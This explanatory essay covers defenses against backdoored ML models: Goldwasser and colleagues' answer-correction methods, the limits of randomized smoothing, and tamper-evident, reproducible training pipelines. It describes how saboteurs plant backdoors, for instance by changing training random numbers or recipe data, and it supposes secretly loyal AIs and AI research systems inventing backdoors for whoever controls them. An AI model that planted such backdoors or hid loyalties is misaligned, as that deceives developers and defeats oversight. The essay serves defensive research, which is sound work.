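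Suppose a model estimates house prices, and the true price is close to a linear function of the house's features, meaning each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit. The saboteur has made the estimate for one house far too low. The owner can't simply copy the method for *ax* mod *p*, because house features don't wrap around to zero at some limit, and adding a random amount could produce a house outside the range the model was trained on.

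Instead, the owner picks two random houses that lie on a straight line with the target house in the space of possible features. The method chooses them so that each looks like an ordinary random house on its own, which means the model is probably right about both. The owner then extends the line through their prices to the target. Say the target is at position 0 on the line and the random houses are at 4 and 5. If the model prices the random houses at 240 and 250, the target should cost 200. The owner repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate.

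The process magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 241 instead of 240, the estimate would have been 205, turning an error of 1 into an error of 5. With *n* features, the basic method guarantees only that errors grow by at most a factor of 20*n*, which is 2,000 for a house with 100 features.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove such results for three types of pattern:

| Correct answers are close to | What the owner gets | Main cost |
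|---|---|---|
| A linear function of *n* numbers | A corrected answer to one question at a time | Errors grow by up to 20*n* |
| A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* numbers | A corrected answer to one question at a time | Errors grow by up to a constant times *nd*², all raised to the power *d* |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | A complete clean model | Fresh, correctly labeled examples |

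For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 numbers, the factor is at least hundreds of millions, so the model would have to be almost perfect on ordinary inputs. They show that similar growth is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parity patterns in which no nonzero weight is very small. A parity pattern depends only on whether the number of "yes" values in some group of inputs is odd or even. Shallow decision trees, which reach an answer after a few yes-or-no questions, are Fourier-heavy. The owner queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then works out their weights from fresh examples and discards the model. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so the saboteur cannot influence the result by choosing where the model is wrong.

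These methods don't inspect the weights, so they work even against an undetectable backdoor. Randomized smoothing, a popular defense that adds noise to an input and combines the model's answers to the noisy versions, can fail against one. A saboteur who wants to control the answer for one house can also corrupt the answers for all similar houses, and smoothing then returns the saboteur's answer. The houses on the line are usually too far from the target to be affected.

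### Why the method does not work for every model

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such method can work efficiently for every kind of data. If the correct answers followed no pattern, the owner could learn nothing about the answer that matters from the answers to other questions. Cleaning the model would then take about as much data as training a new one.

Access to the weights doesn't remove this obstacle in general. Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a game in which an attacker chooses a backdoored function and a defender must recognize the trigger when it arrives. As Kaneko recounts, they proved that an efficient defense exists whenever the type of function is efficiently learnable, and that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense works for all programs of moderate size. So a method that works on large models will have to use something special about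 the task or the model's training.

The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible range, but real houses and sentences are not. And an owner can measure a model's accuracy only on questions that someone can answer correctly.

### Recording and repeating the training

Owners can also try to protect the training process. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes the goal as preventing anyone from making secret or unauthorized changes to a model's weights, training data or training infrastructure. One danger it considers is a secret loyalty, where a model serves someone's interests while hiding this from its developer and other legitimate parties. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues for such protection in government, where over 60 percent of US federal employees now use AI daily.

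Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that AI companies record all training data in a log that nobody can alter later, audit the finished model, and prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, adds that any critical update should require several people's approval. A company can make its log hard to alter by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later one, which others will notice if they have kept a copy.

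With a complete record of the training, someone else could repeat it and compare the weights, the way independent rebuilders check software with reproducible builds. This is harder for a large model. Computers round decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and thousands of processors working together may not add them in the same order each time. These small differences can grow during training. A second run also costs about as much as the first.

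Auditors could save money by repeating only randomly chosen parts of the training run. Suppose the company saves the weights at 1,000 points during training, and an auditor repeats 50 of the stages between them. If a saboteur tampered with only one stage, the auditor has a 5 percent chance of catching the tampering. That risk may deter an employee who fears prison, but not necessarily an AI system with nothing to lose.

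The trainer could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the training program correctly, similar to the proofs in Zebra. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by changing only those numbers. The owner could supply them, or several organizations could generate them jointly, so that they are random as long as one participant is honest. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself.

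### An honest run of a dishonest recipe

As with software builds, repeating the training shows only that the trainer followed the recorded recipe. If the designer put examples that teach a backdoor into the official training data, every honest repetition will reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that checking the computation helps an owner who rents computers much more than one who pays for expertise.

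Approval rules have the same weakness, because people may approve a harmful change they don't understand. Banerjee considers AI systems that do research the most dangerous route to a secret loyalty, since they could invent new kinds of backdoor for whoever controls them. An AI system that writes the training code and generates the training data already designs the recipe.

A recorded recipe could narrow such a designer's options. Suppose other people choose the training program and the example inputs, and the random numbers come from a public lottery held after the recipe is fixed. If the designer supplies only the labels and nobody edits the weights afterwards, the run comes close to the conditions of Kaneko's theorem. The designer could still plant a backdoor, but not one whose rule is cryptographically hard to learn. Defenders would still need examples of the backdoor's triggers to reconstruct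 its rule.

### How much of a modern AI model this protects

None of the proven methods for removing backdoors covers a modern language model as a whole. For example, to apply one when asking a model whether a contract is fair, the owner would have to generate random contracts whose answers together determine the answer for the original, and nobody knows how to do that. Rewording the question isn't enough, because a saboteur can choose a trigger that survives rewording, such as a company's name.

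The methods could protect narrow models whose answers are nearly linear, but an owner who knows this about the answers may be able to train a simple replacement. Protected training pipelines are more useful today because they make it harder for an outsider or a single employee to tamper with a model of any size. They give little protection against whoever wrote the training recipe.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for broader patterns in real data that allow the same kind of correction, and using the model's weights as well as its answers. For a practical task, researchers would need a way to turn any question into several random ones. Each random question must look like an ordinary one, so that the model is probably right about it. Together, the answers must determine the answer to the original question, and small errors must not grow much in the process.

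A good test of the defense would use scientific calculations that are too complicated to write as a formula but change smoothly with their inputs. One team could plant backdoors in models for such a calculation, knowing everything about the defense except its random numbers. Another team would correct the models' answers without looking for the backdoors. If the corrected answers stayed accurate on inputs that trigger the backdoors, even as the first team used more capable AI systems, this would be the first good evidence that the defense can protect a model too complex for anyone to specify.
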